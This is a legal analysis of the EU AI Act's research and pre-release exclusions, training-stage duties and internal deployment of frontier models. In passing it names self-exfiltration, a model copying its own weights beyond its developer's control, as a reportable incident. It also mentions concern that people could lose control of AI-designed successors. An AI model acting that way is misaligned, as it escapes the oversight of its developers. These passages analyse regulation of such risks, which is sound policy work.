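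Recital 159 shows that EU legislators have accepted that privately funded research can be scientific. Pistillo also points to the EU treaties, under which research policy should make European industry more competitive. These are reasons to let companies use the exclusion for some projects, but they do not override the words "sole purpose". A system that improves a company's next product has a commercial purpose even if the work is also scientific.

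A frontier company's main work should therefore fall outside Article 2(6) under either definition. The uncertain cases are models that a company trains only for research and never intends to sell. The table applies both definitions, and then the "sole purpose" condition, to four more examples.

| Model or system | Scientific by REACH's tests | Scientific by the GDPR's definition | Science as sole purpose |
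|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's simulation of how a fruit fly moves, built with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone also uses it for a product |
| A very large model that a public consortium trains only for particle physics | Passes on purpose, fails on scale | Yes | Yes |
| A company's system for finding faults in AI models, with all results published | Depends on whether the company uses the results in its products | Yes | Doubtful if the company repairs its own products with the results |
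| A coding agent that a company sells and also uses in its research | No | Arguably, for the research use | No |

EU copyright law instead defines the organisation, not the activity, an approach that Quintais (2025) connects with AI research in *What Is a 'Research Organisation' and Why It Matters*. Universities and similar bodies have special permission to mine texts and data for scientific research, but ordinary commercial companies do not. A rule like this in the AI Act would deny frontier companies the exclusion without any inquiry into their purposes. Article 2(6) has no such rule, and Wernick and Meding cite commentary accepting that a corporate unit such as Google Health may, in some circumstances, do scientific research.

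### Why publishing a model may end the protection

Article 2(6) covers too little for many academics. Machine-learning researchers usually publish their code and model weights with their papers so that others can check the results and build on them, and major conferences such as NeurIPS encourage this. According to Wernick and Meding, ICML's research ethics rules require compliance with the AI Act.

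Wernick and Meding see a conflict between the practice of posting research models online and the wording of the exclusion. Article 2(6) covers systems and models that their developers put into service, but it does not mention placing on the market. Researchers who post a model on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face make it available to anyone in the EU, and the definition of placing on the market includes doing so for free. The exclusion may therefore end when they publish the model. Wernick and Meding cite Finck's 2025 article for the view that the exclusion is precarious in practice.

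A university group in Ghent might train a 7-billion-parameter language model on 3 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) to study how models learn grammar. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, so training this model would take about 1.26 × 10^23 operations, just above the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model.

- While only the group and a partner laboratory in Turin use the model for their research, Article 2(6) protects it.
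- When the group uploads the weights, it may become the provider of a general-purpose model. If it chooses a free and open-source licence, it owes only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.
- If the group restricts the licence to scientific use, the model no longer counts as open source. The group then also owes technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model.
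- If the group adds a web page where visitors can try the model, it has published an AI system. A page designed for grading students' essays could come under the rules for high-risk systems from December 2027.

The third possibility is particularly awkward because a research-only licence, the natural way to show a scientific purpose, could leave the group with more duties than an unrestricted release would.

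The group could reply that it did not act "in the course of a commercial activity", which is part of the definition of making a model available on the market. In its Blue Guide to product law, the Commission understands commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. It decides case by case, considering factors such as how regularly the supplier provides goods and with what intentions. A non-profit organisation's supplies can count as commercial activity, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not. In a later commentary that Wernick and Meding cite, Finck finds it difficult to assess whether collaborations between different kinds of partners are commercial.

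Wernick and Meding favour a broad meaning of "commercial". They argue that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, and that a narrow meaning would defeat this purpose by exempting public bodies. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a public authority that builds a system and uses it itself puts that system into service, which requires no commercial activity. A court could therefore treat the Ghent group's free upload as non-commercial without exempting government departments. The group would have a weaker case if a company had paid for the project and planned to use the model.

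*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* interprets the exclusion as also covering a system that its developer places on the market solely for research. This reading would protect the upload, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act's text, which mentions only putting into service. A group that offers its weights to everyone would also have difficulty showing that research is the only purpose of the release. Hacker and colleagues, whom Pistillo cites, doubt that any public release would satisfy that condition.

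Another possible defence is that publication is part of research. Wernick and Meding find arguments on both sides. Other scientists may need the weights to repeat an experiment, but the Oxford dictionary defines research as a systematic investigation, which the group has finished before it uploads anything. A court might interpret the exclusion generously because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of science. Wernick and Meding doubt that this settles the matter, because the legislators wrote specific exceptions for research and did not mention publication.

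Company researchers face a similar risk. Wernick and Meding warn that publishing an early model with a conference paper may make the Act's duties apply earlier to the whole project the model belongs to.

Fines can reach €15 million for breaking some of the rules on high-risk systems and €35 million for prohibited practices, but Wernick and Meding consider research organisations an unlikely priority for enforcement. Their main concern is that cautious legal departments will stop scientists from publishing work that the Act allows. They put the probability that the Act will influence research at more than 50 percent, by analogy with the GDPR, whose effects on medical research emerged gradually.

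### Proposed remedies

Wernick and Meding suggest ways for researchers to reduce the risk under the current text. A group could publish only a model rather than a complete system, because the high-risk rules apply to systems. It could also state that the intended purpose is scientific research, or restrict other uses through the licence. They accept that these measures give limited certainty. None of these measures would solve the Ghent group's problem, because the duties for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and a model under a research-only licence does not qualify for the open-source relief.

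Wernick and Meding, like Finck, therefore want the EU to amend the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation. The EU would have to clarify when academic publication triggers duties, whether disclaimers and licence terms are valid, and how far scientists may study prohibited kinds of AI. Where duties apply, research institutions would receive the same concessions as small companies and start-ups. They add that none of this should help commercial developers avoid their obligations.

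Bizzaro and Napolitano call for detailed guidelines and "safe harbors", conditions under which researchers could be sure they comply. They blame the present uncertainty on a division between commercial and non-commercial research that no longer reflects how universities and companies develop AI together.

The Commission recognised the need for guidelines on both research exclusions when it proposed the AI Omnibus in late 2025. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists pre-clinical research and product development among the areas where stakeholders want more clarity. Guidelines for those areas might help a hospital without settling how Article 2(6) applies to a frontier laboratory. They also would not bind the courts, so only an amendment or a judgment could give the Ghent group full certainty.

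### Why large companies can still claim the exclusion

Article 2(6) is too narrow for universities mainly because they publish. A frontier company that keeps a model on its own computers avoids that problem. If in-house use counts as "putting into service", which is disputed, the company would only have to show that it built the model specifically for science and uses it for nothing else.

The company controls most of the evidence about whether science is the system's only purpose, including training plans, budgets and records of who used the model. Its public statements may undermine its claim. A company that tells investors an automated researcher will speed up its next product can hardly claim that the system is only for science. Without such statements, officials would need internal documents. The AI Office can demand information from providers, but a company relying on Article 2(6) could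 argue that this power does not cover excluded models.

A company could also use the exclusion through a joint project, by paying a university to train and test a model and then using the findings in its own product. Only the product, not the research model, would have to comply with the Act. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* identifies a more direct abuse, in which a developer presents a commercially driven system as research to avoid regulation.

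These possibilities make the clause difficult to reform. If legislators extended Article 2(6) to models placed on the market for research, the Ghent group could publish safely, but a frontier company could also release a powerful model under a research label. Legislators could limit the extension to free publication by non-profit bodies, and to models below the threshold for systemic risk. REACH's requirement of controlled conditions would exclude risky industrial work, but it would not help the Ghent group, because nobody can control how other people use weights they have downloaded.

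## Development before release under the AI Act, and the duties that apply during training

A company that builds a frontier model for sale will rarely qualify for the scientific research exclusion, but it can rely on the pre-release exclusion in Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act. This keeps "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model outside the Act until someone places the result on the market or puts it into service. The work does not have to be scientific, since Recital 25 extends the exclusion to product-oriented research.

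Other provisions of the Act appear to impose duties during the same period. Article 52 can require a developer to notify the Commission before training starts, and Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's development. The Act does not explain how these provisions fit with Article 2(8). LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a briefing for lawyers, lists whether the Act is relevant during development as one of the doubts facing companies that must interpret "an opaque legal text".

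### The scope of Article 2(8)

Article 2(8) excludes activities, unlike Article 2(6), which excludes certain finished systems and models. Pistillo therefore regards Article 2(8) as consistent with the Act's general scope rather than as an exception to it. The Act applies once a provider releases a model or puts a system into service, and Article 2(8) confirms that earlier work does not trigger it.

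Before deployment, a developer plans, experiments, pre-trains the model and then post-trains it. Pistillo finds it unclear whether the exclusion covers all of this work. The word "any" in the exclusion suggests that it does, and the European Commission's general FAQ lists research, development and prototyping before release among the Act's exemptions. The doubt arises because the Act's chapter on general-purpose models refers directly to training and development.

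The exclusion removes only duties under the AI Act. Its second sentence requires developers to comply with other EU law, so data-protection law still applies to personal data in a training set.

### Testing in real-world conditions

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the last sentence of Article 2(8). Article 3(57) defines this as temporary testing of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. The testing must aim to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A test that follows the Act's rules for real-world testing does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service.

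*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, by Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, applies these rules to hospitals. A hospital might test a diagnostic system for six months with its patients' consent and the authorities' approval. Without such a trial, doctors could not rely on the system's recommendations while it was still in development. Meszaros and colleagues point out that the Act never defines "real-world conditions", so it is uncertain when a system has left the laboratory.

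One of their examples is a system that records consultations in a hospital room and sends them to the developer's laboratory, but shows the doctors nothing. If the developer built the system for diagnosis, running it on live consultations may still count as testing it for that purpose. If the developer is only checking the hardware, the data connection or the effect of background noise, the work may stay within the exclusion.

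A frontier developer would face the same question if it ran an unreleased model on copies of customers' live requests and showed the answers only to its staff. By the same reasoning, this would probably be a real-world test, because a general assistant is meant to answer almost any request.

Losing the exclusion would matter less to the frontier developer than to the supplier of a diagnostic system. Article 60's detailed rules on consent and approval apply to high-risk systems, and a general coding agent is not usually high-risk, even if testers let it work on strangers' live software projects. The Act's prohibitions, including the ban on harmful manipulation, would apply to the test, but the developer would not need an authority's approval under Article 60. The definition of real-world testing also mentions only systems, so it is unclear whether such a test affects the separate duties for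 models.

#### Ways to disguise a real-world test

Meszaros and colleagues also describe hypothetical ways to run a real-world test while claiming to be in the laboratory:

- A Belgian company trains a model on data it has collected, then hires an Indian company to test it on patients in India.
- A developer says that it is working in a simulation, but keeps feeding live data into it.
- A developer splits a diagnostic platform into three systems. It gets approval to test the one that prepares the images, and keeps the two that make diagnoses in the laboratory, where they benefit indirectly from the test.

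The authors expect such schemes to fail, because the Act covers systems that affect people in the EU wherever the provider is based. This argument is good when the patients are in the EU but weaker for the trial in India, since the Act covers a provider or deployer outside the EU only if someone uses the system's output in the EU. A regulator would have to argue that the Belgian company uses the output there when it studies the results, or that the company is itself the deployer.

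Frontier developers do something similar to the scheme with live data, but for innocent reasons, when they train agents on practice copies of real websites. A copy that never changes is a simulation, but one that the developer refreshes every hour from the live site is harder to classify.

### Why an unreleased model may not be a general-purpose model

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, in Article 3(63), excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97 describes this exception more narrowly, limiting it to models used for the "sole purpose" of those activities. An unreleased model that a company's staff also use to draft contracts might therefore fit the article's wording but not the recital's. Recital 97 also addresses models that a company builds into its own systems or uses in internal processes,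 which becomes relevant once staff start working with the model.

The exception in Article 3(63) goes further than Article 2(8), which places work on the model outside the Act. Under Article 3(63), the model itself is not a general-purpose AI model, so duties that apply to such models do not apply to it. The exception also has no rule on real-world testing. A developer that lost the protection of Article 2(8) by testing a model on the public internet could still argue that the model did not meet the definition.

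The definition of a provider poses a similar problem, because a company becomes a provider by developing a model and placing it on the market. Read literally, these definitions would rule out any duty before release. Recital 97 supports that reading, since under it the obligations apply "once" a model is on the market.

The European Commission considered research models when it set its rule of thumb of 10^23 operations. In a footnote to its guidelines, it explains that it changed the figure after the public consultation. Several of its earlier examples were smaller models that academic groups and non-profits had trained only for research, and it decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. The change helps small research groups but does not affect frontier companies.

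### How the Commission reconciles the provisions

In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers that predates the guidelines, the European Commission accepts that "as a general matter" the Act does not apply before release. But it says some duties "explicitly or implicitly" concern the development of models that a company intends to place on the market. Its examples are notification, documentation of training and testing, and the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk. The AI Office expects discussions with developers of the most capable models to begin early in development.

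The same page quotes the definition of a general-purpose AI model but leaves out the exception for research, so it does not address the strongest textual objection. The guidelines later quoted the full definition.

Two familiar principles of interpretation help the Commission. Courts often let a specific rule prevail over a general one in the same law, and they avoid readings that would leave a provision with no effect. These principles help less with some provisions, which would still have a purpose if they applied only from release.

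### Notification before training

Under Article 52, developers have two weeks to give notification, starting when a model meets the threshold for systemic risk or when "it becomes known that it will be met". Recital 112 explains that developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can tell beforehand whether a model will meet the threshold, and that early notice helps the AI Office anticipate the model's arrival on the market.

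The recital is plainly about planning before release. A company could reply that the words "will be met" would still have a use after release, but that would take an unusual case, such as releasing a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and then continuing to train it, knowing that it would soon pass 10^25.

Notification also conflicts less with Article 2(8) than the other duties do, because sending a notice does not restrict research and the developer can continue training as planned. In its FAQ, the European Commission calls this duty straightforward and expects companies training such models to send notices "without any further delay".

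The duty to notify therefore probably applies during training if the developer intends to release its model, but it would be harder to enforce before release. If the developer abandoned the project, it could argue that it had never become the model's provider and so could not be fined. If it released the model, the Commission could then penalise it for the late notice.

#### An example with dates

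Suppose a company plans a model with 2 × 10^11 parameters and will train it on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, training requires

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

A training run that uses 1.8 × 10^25 operations over 90 days at a steady rate performs 2 × 10^23 operations a day. It reaches 10^23, the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model, halfway through the first day, and 10^25, the threshold for systemic risk, at the end of day 50.

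The company knows this long before day 50. The European Commission lets developers estimate computation either from the model's design, as above, or from the hardware. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run will need about 5,800 chips for 90 days, which the company has to reserve in advance.

Say that the company settles the design and reserves the chips on 2 March, and starts training on 1 April.

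| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The company knows that the planned run will exceed 10^25 operations |
| 16 March | Notification is due, if the two weeks run from 2 March |
| 1 April | Training starts |
| 15 April | Notification is due, if the company can say that it knew only when training started |
| 20 May | The run reaches 10^25 operations |
| 3 June | Notification would be due if only actually reaching the threshold counted |
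| 29 June | Pre-training ends |

The company might argue that on 2 March it had only a plan, not knowledge, because it could still cancel or shorten the run. This argument is weaker once training begins, because the Commission expects developers to make the estimate before a large pre-training run. On the strictest view, a notice given on 3 June would be 79 days late.

The computation used to generate synthetic training data can put a model over the threshold even if its own training run falls below it. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, partly on 5 × 10^12 tokens generated by an older model with 2 × 10^11 parameters. Generating each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so generating the data takes about 2 × 10^24 operations. Unless the data are publicly accessible, the Commission counts these operations too, which brings the total to about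 1.1 × 10^25. It does not count the computation used to train the older model.

A developer that contests the presumption of systemic risk before training can support its argument only with forecasts. The Commission may consider evidence that arrives after the notification, and may set conditions for reviewing the case again. If it accepts the developer's argument, the extra duties end then.

### Documentation of training

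The technical documentation under Article 53 has to cover how the developer trained and tested the model, but the article does not set a date for starting the documentation.

Developers nevertheless need to keep records during training, because they cannot reconstruct everything later. According to the European Commission, the file must include the model's energy consumption, which a developer may estimate from the computing resources used if it does not know the figure. A year later, it would be much harder to work out which datasets the engineers had removed and why.

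The duty to have a copyright policy also affects training. Publishers can reserve their rights against text mining, and a developer has to identify these reservations when it collects data. If it ignores them, deleting the texts after training does not remove what the model learned from them, so the developer might have to retrain the model.

Article 53 still makes sense if it becomes binding only at release, like the technical file in product law. On that reading, it does not conflict with Article 2(8), and a developer that never releases its model does not have to produce documentation.

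### Risk assessment and security during training

Article 55 is harder to reconcile with the exclusion. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. The European Commission cites this as an explicit reference to the development phase.

But the wording identifies development as a source of risk without specifying when the duty begins. A company could argue that it complies by checking, shortly before release, whether anything done in development has made the model dangerous.

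The recitals support an earlier start. The law firm Freshfields points to Recitals 114 and 115, under which providers should assess risks and protect the model throughout its lifecycle. Under the guidelines, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, that lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu concludes that, once a model qualifies as general-purpose, the lifecycle duties cover everything from that point onwards.

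In its FAQ, the European Commission suggests a later starting point for the extra duties. It says that they apply once a model meets the condition for systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training passes 10^25 operations. In the example, this would be at the end of day 50, although the lifecycle began on day 1. The two statements are compatible if the developer must take earlier stages into account once the duties apply, but then it is unclear what duties it has on day 20. A cautious company would start its risk assessment on day 1, since it already knows that the model will pass the threshold.

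The starting date matters for security. A thief who copied the weights on day 80 would have a nearly complete pre-trained model, and stronger protection at release would come too late. The Commission's FAQ includes cyberattacks, theft of the weights and self-exfiltration (a model copying its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control) among the serious incidents that providers must report, and all three can happen before release.

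The case for applying duties before release is even weaker for Article 55 than for Article 52. Reducing a risk may require the developer to change its training data, restrict the model's tools or stop the training run. Such requirements would regulate the "development activity" that Article 2(8) excludes, whereas the notice under Article 52 would not. Article 55 would also still have substantial effect if it applied only after release, so the argument that a provision must not be read in a way that makes it useless does little to support the Commission's position.

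A duty to assess models just before release has better support than a duty during pre-training. The European Commission notes that providers of open-source models may need to deal with systemic risks before they publish the weights, because some measures are harder to take afterwards. Testing the finished model in the weeks before publication would address that concern without any duty during pre-training.

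### New versions of a model already on the market

The Commission's broad view of what counts as one model also affects the exclusion in Article 2(8). If everything a company derives from one pre-training run is the same model, the exclusion ends for all later versions once the company releases the first.

Suppose the company in the example releases its model in September and continues post-training it until February, when it sells the result under a new name. Under the Commission's approach, the work from September to February concerns a model already on the market, so the duties under Articles 53 and 55 apply throughout, even though no customer has access to the new version. If the company instead starts a new pre-training run in September, it begins a new model, and the dispute over Article 2(8) arises again.

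Outsiders often cannot tell which of these has happened. The European Commission acknowledges that deciding whether a release is a new model may require technical details that companies do not publish. A company that claimed the exclusion would therefore have to explain the model's origins to the AI Office.

### The Code of Practice during development

The Code of Practice is clearer than the Act about work before release. According to the passages Pistillo quotes, signatories are to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development before it reaches the market.

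Measure 1.2 makes this a continuing process. Signatories can run lighter evaluations at points they choose in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation, and carry out the full assessment before release. In the example, the company might run automated tests every 15 days and leave the more expensive tests with outside experts until after post-training.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories continue to develop, release or use a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. If a test on day 60 of a training run showed that the model could help with biological weapons beyond the limit the company had set, the company would have to reduce the risk before continuing. This is a stronger commitment than anything in Article 53, and it could delay a very expensive run.

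Signatories also report on development. Pistillo notes that their Model Reports describe how a model has helped to develop other models and which techniques the company intends to use on it over the next six months. Signatories send these reports to the AI Office, according to the European Commission. Companies that are not signatories instead report how they intend to comply with the Act.

However, a voluntary code cannot widen the scope of the law it implements. If Article 55 does not apply before release, a signatory that ignored Measure 4.2 on day 60 would have broken its commitment but not the Act. It would face the legal consequences at release, when it could no longer cite full adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance. The European Commission also says that the AI Office may consider commitments under the Code when setting a fine, which gives signatories another reason to keep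 them.

### If the developer does not intend to release the model

In its early questions and answers, the Commission applied duties during development only to models "intended for" the market. On that reading, a company that trains a model only for its own use would have no duty to notify, whatever the model's size, unless its in-house use counted as placing the model on the market.

Intentions are hard to check and can change. If the company in the example planned to keep its model but decided on 1 September to sell it, more than three months would have passed since the run reached the threshold. Under a sensible reading, the company would have two weeks from its decision, until 15 September, but the Act does not provide for this case. The company would also have an incentive to postpone the formal decision. Officials could look for other evidence of its plans, such as presentations to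 investors or contracts with early customers.

### Changes in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the main amending law in the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and left Article 2(8) unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended Act, lists 11 changes and finds that none rolled back a rule already in force, so the duties on providers of general-purpose models continue.

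The amendments changed the rules for real-world testing. Article 60 previously applied only to stand-alone high-risk uses, such as recruitment. It now extends to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, so it can cover many of the hospital trials that Meszaros and colleagues discuss. Member states may create their own testing frameworks for certain other products, such as vehicles and aircraft.

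The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. A frontier company could apply to test an agent there under supervision, although smaller companies have priority.

The AI Act's new bans on AI that generates non-consensual explicit images or child sexual abuse material apply to providers when they place a system on the market or put it into service, not when they develop it. According to a recital, the bans should not prevent companies from developing the underlying technical capabilities.

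The Commission's later guidance has not settled the conflict either. Its FAQ discusses the Omnibus proposal, so it came after the guidelines, but it repeats their approach to notification and the lifecycle.

### Duties at each stage

The table follows the Commission's interpretation and uses the 90-day training run from the example. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice have further commitments at every stage from pre-training onwards.

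| Stage | Developer that intends to release | Developer that does not intend to release |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and reserving chips | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will exceed 10^25 operations | No duty to notify, unless planned in-house use counts as placing on the market |
| Pre-training, days 1 to 50 | Keep the records needed for Article 53 and follow a copyright policy; whether Article 55 already applies is unclear | No duties under the AI Act; other EU law applies |
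| Pre-training, days 51 to 90 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and report serious incidents, though Article 2(8) gives grounds to dispute this | No duties under the AI Act; other EU law applies |
| Post-training and closed tests | The same duties, plus evaluation of the model before release | No duties under the AI Act; other EU law applies |
| Testing in real-world conditions | Article 2(8) no longer protects the test; high-risk systems need approval and normally participants' consent | The same rules for the test |
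| In-house use | The duties above continue | Depends on whether the use counts as placing on the market or putting into service |
| Release | All duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk apply | If the company changes its plans, it must notify and meet the same duties |

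## Models used only inside the company that built them

Employees can start working with a frontier model as soon as it is useful to them, which may be months before customers get access. This is called internal deployment, and it is the hardest case for the AI Act. The model already does real work, so the company is no longer only developing it, but nobody outside the company can use it yet. The Act has no clear rule for this. Pistillo sets out several ways the Act could apply, but accepts that the question remains open.

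### Forms of internal use

A company may use a model internally before releasing it, or keep it in-house permanently. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to a company document that Pistillo cites. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, and more employees adopted the model over time.

Definitions differ slightly over who counts as an insider. Meta counts only its own personnel, while researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also allow for a few outside experts.

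A company's legal department might use an unreleased model to draft contracts, and its personnel department might use it to sort job applications. Employees' uses range from getting help with a paragraph to handing whole projects to agents that work with little supervision. Researchers worry most about companies using these models to build the next one, because people might lose the ability to understand or control systems that AI has largely designed.

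*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares internal use of a model with its release. Customers get a model with content filters, training to refuse harmful requests and limited permissions. Employees may get a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. They may also connect it to the company's private code, let it start training runs or have it direct other AI systems. The same underlying model can therefore pose different risks inside the company than outside it. An employee with the right permissions could cause harm with it, deliberately or through a badly written prompt.

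### Putting a system into service for own use

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to any provider that puts an AI system into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Under Article 3(11), this includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Pistillo takes "supply" to mean making available, as in other EU product laws, and notes that the definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users inside and outside the company. On this reading, an American company puts its in-house coding agent into service in the EU when staff in its Paris office first use it.

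The company could object that its staff are only testing the agent. Software companies often have employees use a product before release to find faults, and the company could argue that the product's intended purpose is to serve customers. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, which may not exist for an in-house tool. Pistillo suggests that if a provider intends to use a system internally, that is its intended purpose. This is convincing for a tool built for staff but less so for a future product that staff are trying out. Whether the company relies on the agent's work would probably be the best evidence of whether staff are only testing it. If code written by the agent goes into the company's working software, they are doing more than looking for faults.

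There may also be no clear first day of use because, as Kwon and Casper point out, a model can pass gradually from experiment to daily reliance. Ten engineers might try an agent in March and two thousand employees might depend on it by June, without anyone formally deciding to deploy it. The pre-release exclusion in Article 2(8) ends when the company puts the system into service, so the company has an incentive to describe every stage as a test.

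Even if the Act covers the system, it may require very little. The European Commission says in its FAQ that minimal-risk systems carry no obligations. While preparing the proposal for the Act, it estimated that 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements. A coding agent would normally be one of them. The Act is stricter about some other internal tools. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

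The duties to evaluate a frontier model, protect its weights and report serious incidents are in the separate rules for general-purpose models. For those models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market.

### A broad reading of placing on the market

Internal use might count as placing a model on the market. Article 3(10) defines "making available on the market" as supply in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free, for distribution or use "on the Union market". To interpret "commercial activity", Pistillo looks beyond the Blue Guide to the EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation, whose definition of the term includes use in a trader's own business. If the same meaning applied here, a company would place a model on the market by giving it to its staff for their work.

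Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words. It would also remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, because only internal use outside a business context would count solely as putting into service. The comparison with the deforestation regulation can also support the opposite conclusion, because its legislators expressly included a trader's own business and the AI Act's did not.

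The two definitions also differ in their geographical wording. Putting into service requires use "in the Union", whereas making available requires use "on the Union market". If a company gives an employee in Paris access to its model, the model is used in the Union, but the company is not obviously offering it on a market.

The argument is stronger if the Paris office is a separate company, as foreign subsidiaries often are. An American parent and its French subsidiary are two legal persons, so a regulator could argue that they meet product law's two-party requirement and that the parent supplies the model to another business. The company could reply that they form one group and that no outsider gets access. If the regulator's argument succeeded, whether the Act applied could depend on how a company organised its European offices.

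### Staff in the EU and output used there

Under Article 2(1)(b), the Act also applies to deployers established or located in the EU, and the definition of a deployer does not exclude internal use. Pistillo suggests that employees in the EU could qualify as deployers if they use a coding agent that their employer developed overseas. The employer or its local subsidiary seems more likely to qualify, because a deployer uses a system under its own authority and staff normally act under their employer's authority.

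This route depends partly on the rule about own use. In guidelines that Pistillo cites, the Commission interprets "use" broadly, but only once a system has been placed on the market or put into service. If the company could show that its Paris staff were still testing the agent, their work might not count as use. Treating the company as a deployer also would not subject it to the duties for general-purpose models, because those fall on providers.

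Article 2(1)(c) of the EU AI Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. In Pistillo's example, a foreign company runs an AI research system abroad and shares the output with staff in the EU, who use it in their work. Code and research reports would probably count as output.

The difficulty with this route is its breadth. Most multinational companies circulate documents between offices, so a single AI-written memo sent to Dublin could bring an internal system in Seattle under the Act. A court might read the provision more narrowly, for example by requiring that the company intended the output to be used in the EU. Like the rule on deployers, Article 2(1)(c) mentions only AI systems, so it does not by itself create duties relating to the model inside the system.

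### Models built into the company's own systems

Pistillo considers Recital 97 a more persuasive basis for those duties than the broad reading of "placing on the market". Under the recital, if a provider integrates its own general-purpose model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use, so the rule appears to cover systems that are never offered to customers.

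The Act would cover most internal use, because a model can do little by itself. To automate research, for instance, a model needs computing power, access to the company's code and permission to run experiments, and adding these makes it part of a system. Only a model that the company had not built into a working system would remain outside the Act. Kwon and Casper likewise expect most general-purpose models in operational use inside companies to come under the Act as parts of systems.

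Pistillo has given the argument more prominence over time. An earlier version, summarised in Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), discussed the position of general-purpose models among the objections to applying the Act. The May 2026 version discusses it among the arguments in favour.

The wording of Article 2(1)(a) is the main obstacle. The same sentence mentions both placing on the market and putting into service for systems, but only placing on the market for models, which looks deliberate. Pistillo speculates that legislators may have seen no need to mention putting models into service because a model in use is normally part of a system.

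A company could also argue that a recital, such as Recital 97, cannot override an article. Pistillo cites Court of Justice judgments for this principle, from *Nilsson* (1998) to *Secab* (2026), but responds with an older case, *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), in which the court accepted that a recital may help to interpret a rule. Whether that is enough depends on how much room for interpretation the article leaves. "Placing on the market" is a fairly open phrase, and Recital 97 could explain what it means for a model inside a system. But if a court decided that the phrase always requires supply to someone else, the recital could not change that.

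A company could also argue that a model which only helps to build its successor fits the research exception in the definition of a general-purpose model. The integration rule would then not apply, because there would be no general-purpose model to integrate. A regulator would answer that the exception ended when the company put the system into service, because the model then counted as being on the market. Each side assumes that its own provision applies first, and the Act's definitions do not specify the order.

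Pistillo also argues that if general-purpose models and the systems containing them were exempt in-house, the Act would apply to internal systems built on narrower models but not to the most capable ones. That would be a strange result, but a company could claim a narrower exemption. It could accept that its coding agent is an AI system under the Act and dispute only the extra duties for the model. Pistillo acknowledges another commentary's view that the model duties are a "light" version of those for systems, which makes it less surprising that the Act might cover an in-house system but not its model.

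### Purely internal processes

Recital 97 also limits the integration rule. The duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this limit applies even if the model would otherwise count as on the market. Pistillo quotes the limit in a footnote, but the summary at the end of the chapter omits it, which makes the Act's coverage look broader than the recital allows.

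The limit still helps the case for covering internal use. If a model used in-house could never be on the market, legislators would have had no reason to exempt only processes that are inessential and do not harm people's rights.

The Commission has turned the exemption into a rule that some internal use counts as placing a model on the market. Freshfields lists such use among the Commission's examples of placing on the market, and Pistillo cites the example in support of the broad reading. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the example applies only if the internal processes are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or affect the rights of people in the EU. A company could object that an exemption for inessential processes does not prove that the Act covers essential ones. The Commission needs an article of the Act to support that claim, and the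 only candidates are the definitions in Article 3.

Some uses are easy to classify under the Commission's approach:

- If employees use an unreleased model to summarise their own meetings, the process is internal and inessential, so the model duties do not apply.
- If a company uses a model to decide which employees to dismiss, it affects their rights, and the duties apply even though no customer is involved.
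- If a social network uses a model to choose what each user sees, the model is essential to the service. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's statement that Grok, xAI's model, would read every post and watch more than 100 million videos a day for this purpose. A model doing that work would count even if no user could send it a prompt.

Writing software is harder to classify. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code. Such a company could argue that the model is not essential because its engineers could write the code themselves, as they did a few years ago. But "essential" may refer to how the company provides its products now, and a company that would miss its release dates without the model would struggle to call it inessential.

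The hardest use to classify is building a successor model. A carmaker's welding robots are clearly essential to the cars it sells, while the software its designers use to sketch a future car is further removed from any customer. An agent that designs the next model's training is like the design software while the successor is still a plan. If the agent also generates the training data and runs the training, it is more like the welding robots.

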